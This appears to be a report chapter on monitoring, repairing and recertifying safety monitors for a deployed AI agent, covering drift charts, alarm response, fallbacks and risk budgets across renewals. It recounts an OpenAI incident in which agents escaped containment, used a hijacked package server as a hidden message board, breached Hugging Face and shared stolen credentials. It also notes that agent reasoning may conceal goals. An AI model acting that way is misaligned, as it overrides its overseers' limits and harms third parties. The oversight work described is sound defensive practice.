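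Feng and colleagues compare three things a hospital could monitor. The first, average precision together with the share of low-risk predictions that are correct, is easy to understand but may hide a problem in one group of patients. The second, separate limits for each group, can reveal that problem but needs more data and a correction for multiple tests. The third and strictest is whether predicted risks are too extreme for any kind of patient. Monitoring this can detect changes sooner, but an alarm may concern only a tiny group or reveal that the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

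The hospital must also choose between ordinary records and data from patients randomly assigned to follow-up or no follow-up. Ordinary records need a correction for the bias caused by doctors acting on the predictions, which random assignment removes. A company can't randomly let suspect actions run on customers' systems, but it could run some of them in an isolated copy of those systems to see what they would have done.

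Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for monitoring after release. They recommend testing first for a change in the data, then for a fall in performance larger than a preset limit. If performance has fallen, they say the developer should find out which patients are affected. They discuss predictive models, not language models.

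This order makes sense when labels are expensive, but it would be risky for the company. Twenty new misses among 333,000 sessions would probably not cause a detectable change in the data, so the company might never start the performance test. It should therefore run some performance checks on a fixed schedule.

Dolin and colleagues also cite a study that used CUSUM charts to track changes in the inputs to medical AI, and work by FDA researchers that applied control charts to radiological data. Such charts could reveal, for example, that a hospital has installed a new scanner, but the hospital would still need confirmed diagnoses to learn whether the model was making more mistakes.

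### A practical set of charts

Each extra chart increases the number of false alarms. If the company ran ten independent daily charts, each with an average run length of 370 days, it would have a false alarm about every 37 days. It should therefore choose a few charts that detect different problems and decide beforehand how often it can investigate an alarm.

Two CUSUM charts of alerts per session, one for increases and one for decreases, would detect lasting changes in the monitor's workload. Charts of the share of sessions screened and the share of invalid outputs would detect technical failures without labels. The betting test on planted cases would provide regular evidence about misses. The company would need to keep adding new kinds of case so the test did not become too easy.

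The company should also label a sample of the sessions that only a second monitor flags. If the 20 new misses a day were of a kind that nobody had planted and neither monitor could recognise, none of these charts would detect them, and the company would probably learn about them from a user who found the damage.

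## Responding to an alarm and accepting the monitor again

The hypothetical company plants five known problem sessions in live traffic every day. Eight days into a month, its betting test on these sessions raises an alarm because the monitor has missed 8 of the 39 planted so far, when a 5% miss rate would have produced about 2. Unlike an ordinary alert about one session, this alarm concerns the monitor itself, so the company has to decide how far it can still rely on the monitor.

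After an alarm, the operator has to verify it, limit reliance on the monitor, find the cause, fix the problem and test the result. The first two steps overlap, because the monitor may keep missing things while the operator verifies the alarm.

### Verifying against a deadline

The company first checks that the planted sessions ran properly and have the right labels. It then runs them through a stored copy of the frozen monitor. If the copy catches the 8 sessions that the live monitor missed, then probably either somebody has changed a setting or part of the session record is not reaching the live monitor. If the copy misses them too, the monitor itself has a weakness.

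How long the company can spend checking an alarm depends on how many more actions would go unstopped in the meantime. At a miss rate of 20%, the company would have 20 unstopped actions a month instead of 5, or one extra every two days, so it could take a day to check. If an update to the agent had caused 20 new misses a day, the same delay would let 20 more actions through. The company doesn't yet know which situation it is in, so it needs to set a short deadline and stop relying on the monitor alone if nobody has shown by then that the alarm is false.

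OpenAI adopted a rule like this for its own research in August 2026. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. A likely violation of a critical security boundary gets the highest priority, and the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

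OpenAI's monitors read the agent's written reasoning, among other things, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research showing that such reasoning does not always describe a model's goals accurately. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. Even so, responders should not clear an alert just because the reasoning looks innocent, since records of what the agent did are better evidence.

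An agent can do a lot in an hour. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) records that on 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 and had shared stolen credentials with other agents by 05:04. OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if paged staff did not respond quickly.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

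| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident were still unaware of the board's significance |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for open network connections | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
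| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a server that supplies software packages | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations, and linked them to the breach the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the 27 June alert. Detection had worked, and responders had found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. A more sensitive detector would probably not have changed the decision to let the evaluation continue. The August rule might have changed it if OpenAI had given the alert the highest priority, because nobody could have shown that the alert was false.

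The July response failed at a later step. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. This was weak evidence that every route was closed. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and they went on to exploit a separate, previously unknown weakness.

OpenAI acknowledges that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the breach. It is writing clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

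The invented company should therefore test the response as well as the detector before it accepts the monitor. It can stage an alarm without telling the on-call staff and measure how long they take to put a fallback in place. One drill a week would take more than a year to produce the 59 successes needed to show a failure rate below 5%, but even a few drills could reveal that nobody answers at weekends. The company should also let any on-call engineer start a fallback alone, but ending one should require a passed test and approval from someone whose work the fallback isn't delaying.

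### Choosing a fallback

The company has four main fallbacks, with very different costs:

| Fallback | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Block the affected kind of session | Users lose a function, such as the database tool | Software can recognise every affected session |
| Send affected sessions to people | 56 extra reviewers if 1% of sessions are affected | People recognise the actions that the monitor misses |
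| Lower the threshold | 12 reviewers instead of 6 if false alarms double | Missed sessions score just below the old threshold |
| Pause the agent | About 333,000 sessions a day | The pause reaches every running agent, and stopping in the middle of a task is safe |

Lowering the threshold is the easiest change, and the company can check the scores of the 8 missed sessions to see whether it would help. If the threshold is 0.9 and they scored between 0.8 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 would catch them. No practical threshold would catch them if they scored 0.01, perhaps because the monitor never read the relevant part. The company may have certified some lower thresholds during its acceptance test, but that certification covers the old conditions, and the alarm is evidence that conditions have changed.

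The reviewers already work at about 93% of capacity and can take on only about 23 more sessions a day. Human review is therefore practical only for a small, well-defined group of sessions, unless the company can bring in trained staff at short notice.

Pausing the agent requires the least knowledge of what went wrong, so it is the safest first step when the possible harm is severe and the cause is unknown. The company can then restore the agent in stages. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each workload separately. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

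Pausing the whole agent in response to the alarm on planted sessions would probably be disproportionate, because it would stop 10 million sessions a month to prevent about 15 extra unauthorised actions, few of them severe. If most of the 8 misses involved the database tool, the company could block that tool and keep the rest of the agent running.

### A maintenance loop, from alarm to repair

Once a fallback is in place, the company needs to find the cause and repair the monitor. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tested a procedure that runs from the alarm to an accepted repair, for a safety classifier that reads a user's prompt and a model's response and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe.

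The classifier stays the same at first. A small probe reads the classifier's internal state and estimates the probability that the verdict agrees with the developer's written policy. If that probability is below 0.5, the system reverses the verdict.

The "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts each have their own probe. A wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, and a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless, so the signs of a mistake may differ. Separate probes produced more agreement with the policy than one shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons.

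The same estimates drive the maintenance loop:

1. For each verdict, the system counts how often the estimated probability of being correct falls below 0.5, and how often it falls below 0.95. This needs no labels.
2. It raises an alarm when one of these counts stays well above its rate in 2,000 earlier items. Like a CUSUM, it adds up the evidence over time.
3. The developer labels 300 new items in the proportions that caused the alarm, and refits the probes.
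4. The developer tests the new probes on another 300 labelled items. They pass if recall is no more than 5 percentage points below its value before the drift, and the share of harmless items blocked is no more than 5 points above.
5. If the probes fail, the developer labels another 300 items and tries again. After four failures, the developer fine-tunes the classifier.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated drift by excluding ten categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, from the probes' training. They then mixed each category into clean traffic, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The system raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. About 420 items from that category would have arrived by then.

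The researchers set the alarm to allow a 30% chance of a false alarm on a clean stream of 19,000 items, and it raised false alarms on 14 of 90 such streams (15.6%). The company handles 19,000 sessions in less than an hour and a half, so at the measured rate it would have two or three false alarms a day. A simpler detector that compared score distributions also found all 100 changes. It was slightly slower, with a median share of 13.4%, but raised no false alarms on the 90 clean streams.

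In a separate set of 100 drift episodes, the loop produced an accepted repair in 79, including 64 on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600. When the researchers removed the label budget and continued until they ran out of data, they repaired 87.

A "repair" here means that the system met the standard, whether or not it improved. Among the 79 accepted updates, recall rose in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. The test was also imprecise. The standard error of measured recall was 3 to 7 points, about as large as the 5-point tolerance, and up to four versions could be tried on the same test items. Luck affected some results, since five episodes that failed under the budget passed in the second experiment with no more labels than the budget allowed, because the audit drew different items.

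The researchers tried the last step, fine-tuning, on one episode in which 3,720 labels had not produced an accepted repair. Fine-tuning raised the classifier's own recall from 76.3% to 82.5%, but the fine-tuned classifier blocked too many harmless items in four of five runs. With new probes added, it passed in all five runs on a larger test set. However, the original classifier with refitted probes also passed on that set, so fine-tuning had only seemed necessary because the earlier test set was small.

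All the labels used for repair came from one language-model judge, GPT-5-Nano, which agreed with human labels on 93% of items in the dataset used for the loop. In a separate experiment with the same dataset and classifier, reversing doubtful verdicts raised agreement with the judge from 92.3% to 94.3% but lowered agreement with the human labels from 95.0% to 94.6%. A loop could therefore keep passing its own tests while moving away from human judgment. The drift was artificial, with one new category added at a time, so the repair rates may not carry over to live traffic.

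In a test of successive drifts, each accepted result became the standard for the next repair, so with a tolerance of 5 points each time, recall could fall from 80% to 60% over four repairs that all passed. Two of the five sequences ended when a new category raised no alarm, because by then the system's reference traffic contained so much harmful material (54% in one case) that the new category did not noticeably change the counts.

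The invented company can use a small test like this to choose which repair to pursue. To accept the repaired monitor, the company needs to collect new problem sessions and run the same binomial test on them as before, with the original 5% limit.

### Dividing the permitted error across renewals

Each acceptance test has some chance of passing a bad monitor, and those chances add up. Dubey and Huo calculate that if a developer issues 100 independent certificates, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is:

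1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

With the company's binomial test, the risk is this high only for monitors that are barely unacceptable. If the company tested one such monitor every month for a year, it would have about a 46% chance of accepting at least one.

Instead of allowing 5% for each test, the company can allow 5% for the whole series and divide it in advance. If it knows the maximum number of tests, it can give each an equal share. If it doesn't, it can give test number *r* a share of:

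5% × 6 ÷ (π² × *r*²)

The first test gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are. The cost is a larger test. These are the fewest problem sessions that could support the 5% miss-rate limit, with no misses:

| Risk allowed | 1st test | 10th test | 100th test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every test | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 5% shared equally by 100 tests | 149 | 149 | 149 |
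| 5% in shrinking shares | 69 | 158 | 248 |

Every attempt has to use up its share, even if the company discards the result. Otherwise the engineers could keep testing until something passed. An unchanged monitor uses its share only once, provided that the cases it receives stay similar to those in the test. The company could also certify several versions at the outset, each with its own share, and later switch between them without another test.

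Dubey and Huo's rules also require fresh data for each new configuration, even when the replacement looks similar. In one experiment, they replaced a language model with a smaller one in a system with a target miss rate of 10%. The miss rate was 8.9% when they set the threshold on fresh data from the new model, but 15.4% when they set it on the old model's scores.

### Agreeing permitted updates beforehand

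Makers of medical devices have a similar problem when they update an AI product, because a significant change normally requires a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration. In its original application, a maker can include a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

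Under the agency's guidance, the maker's plan should describe each modification, set out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release the update, and assess the benefits and risks. The maker doesn't need fresh permission for changes covered by the plan, but still has to test them. A change outside the plan may still require a new application.

The company could write a similar plan when it first accepts its monitor. The plan might let engineers refit a probe on new labelled sessions of familiar kinds. It might also specify the test for the update, the share of the 5% risk and how to restore the old version if the update fails. Replacing the language model behind a reviewer would fall outside the plan and need a new decision from whoever accepted the monitor.

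Such a plan can shorten a repair, because nobody has to negotiate the standard while a fallback is disrupting users' work. But a plan covers only the changes that somebody foresaw, and many small permitted updates can add up to a large change. Each update should therefore have to meet the original limit, not just match the version before it.

### Full tests, partial tests and expiry

How much the company has to test again depends on which part of the old evidence the change affects:

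| Change | Test required |
|---|---|
| Retrained monitor, edited prompt or replacement reviewer model | Full test on new problem sessions |
| New version of the agent's model | Full test on sessions elicited from that version |
| New tool or kind of work, such as payroll | Partial test on that kind of session, if the monitor is unchanged |
| New rule about what is unauthorised | Partial test on newly labelled sessions that the rule affects |
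| New hardware or numerical precision | Comparison of verdicts on stored sessions, then a full test if more than a handful differ |
| More unauthorised actions a month | New calculation of the permitted miss rate, then a full test if the old result no longer meets it |

A partial test is enough only when the company has good reason to think the other results still hold. For example, a new rule against pushing code to the main branch doesn't change the labels for leaked passwords. But if engineers add the rule to the reviewer's prompt, the reviewer counts as a different monitor and needs a full test.

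The last row may require no new sessions. At 125 unauthorised actions a month, for example, the permitted miss rate would be 4%. An old result of 2 misses in 181 has an upper bound of 3.4%, so it would still be good enough. At 167 actions a month, the permitted rate would be about 3%, so the company would need more evidence.

Acceptance should also expire on a fixed date, because some changes go unnoticed. The planted sessions cover familiar failures, so the date mainly guards against failures nobody has thought to plant. There is no obvious interval to choose. With a renewal every six months, the company would run ten tests in five years. If it divided the 5% risk equally among them, each test would need at least 104 problem sessions, including some with kinds of failure discovered since the last test.

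The company should decide in advance what happens if the date passes without a successful test. The sensible default is for the company to put a fallback in place, as it would after an alarm that nobody could show to be false. If managers could extend the date instead, they would be most likely to do so when the engineers were busy and the agent was changing fastest.
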